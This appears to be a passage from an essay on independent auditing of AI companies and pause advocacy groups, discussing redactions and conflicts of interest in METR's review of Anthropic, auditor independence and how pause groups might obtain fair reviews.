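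Under the newer terms, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

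Publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between labs more dangerous, which is a serious reason to redact them. It is also a convenient reason for a company whose rivals would pay a lot for the same information. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In the 2025 review, by contrast, it had found the redactions small and reasonable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress should demand the full version. A second evaluator could examine the hidden evidence without discussing it with METR first. If the two agreed, readers would have a better reason to trust a conclusion they can't check.

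### Who pays the reviewer and who chooses

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Several other AI companies have also given METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR could lose that access by annoying them, and according to Bot Mutiny, it disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions might have this effect. It also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

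Anthropic also had some control over what METR investigated. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the change doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. But outsiders had good reason to want that figure, since a lab can easily exaggerate its commitment to safety.

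Pollution audits in India provide better evidence on how much these arrangements matter. Factories in the state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with 473 factories. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

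Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. That removes some of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. Labs could go further by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewers. Having one reviewer examine several companies would make it harder for them to seek out a lenient one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot of this kind of review, assessing the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

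In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

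Claims about safety will be hard to audit even with standards for controls. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". AI companies rarely make precise, standardized claims about risk, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a lab ran the tests it promised. But the auditor must use judgement to decide whether those tests show that the model is safe, and may be no better calibrated than the lab on that question.

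### Reviewing a pause group

Pause groups have few outside reviewers and couldn't afford an investigation on the scale of METR's. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. At the top of METR's pay range for senior researchers, that would cost about $240,000, which is more than PauseAI spent in an average year.

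A pause group needs much less than that, because most of its claims are public and it has few technical secrets. In a week or two, a reviewer could check the facts in its leaflets, look for evidence that its protests change legislators' minds, and assess its answers to the best arguments that a pause would make AI more dangerous. The group could then publish the review, leaving out only private details about volunteers, donors and politicians.

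Pause groups have plenty of hostile critics, but they are a poor substitute for fair reviewers. Suppose a group's supporter thinks there is a 30% chance that its strategy is doing harm. A hostile critic might condemn a harmful strategy 95% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time, so the critic's condemnation should raise the supporter's estimate only to 31%. If a fair reviewer would condemn a harmful strategy 80% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time, that reviewer's condemnation should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

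Campaigners also know in advance what a hostile critic thinks, and usually hear the criticism after they have committed themselves in public. People in that position mostly defend what they have already said. Labs have the same problem with campaigners who would condemn any release. Hostile critics are still useful for finding factual errors, as the body working for Shell was at Brent Spar, because anyone can check an error once someone points it out.

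Allied groups make friendlier reviewers, but they share too many assumptions. PauseAI was willing to criticize PauseAI US in public over its conduct, yet both believe that a pause is needed, so neither is well placed to test that belief. A better reviewer would be someone who fears an AI catastrophe but doubts that a pause would prevent it. The group and one of its critics could choose the reviewer together, as in an adversarial collaboration, and a donor could pay a fixed fee in advance. The group should be able to correct factual mistakes and publish a reply, but not to veto the review. It should ask for the review before planning its next big campaign, while it can still change its mind easily.
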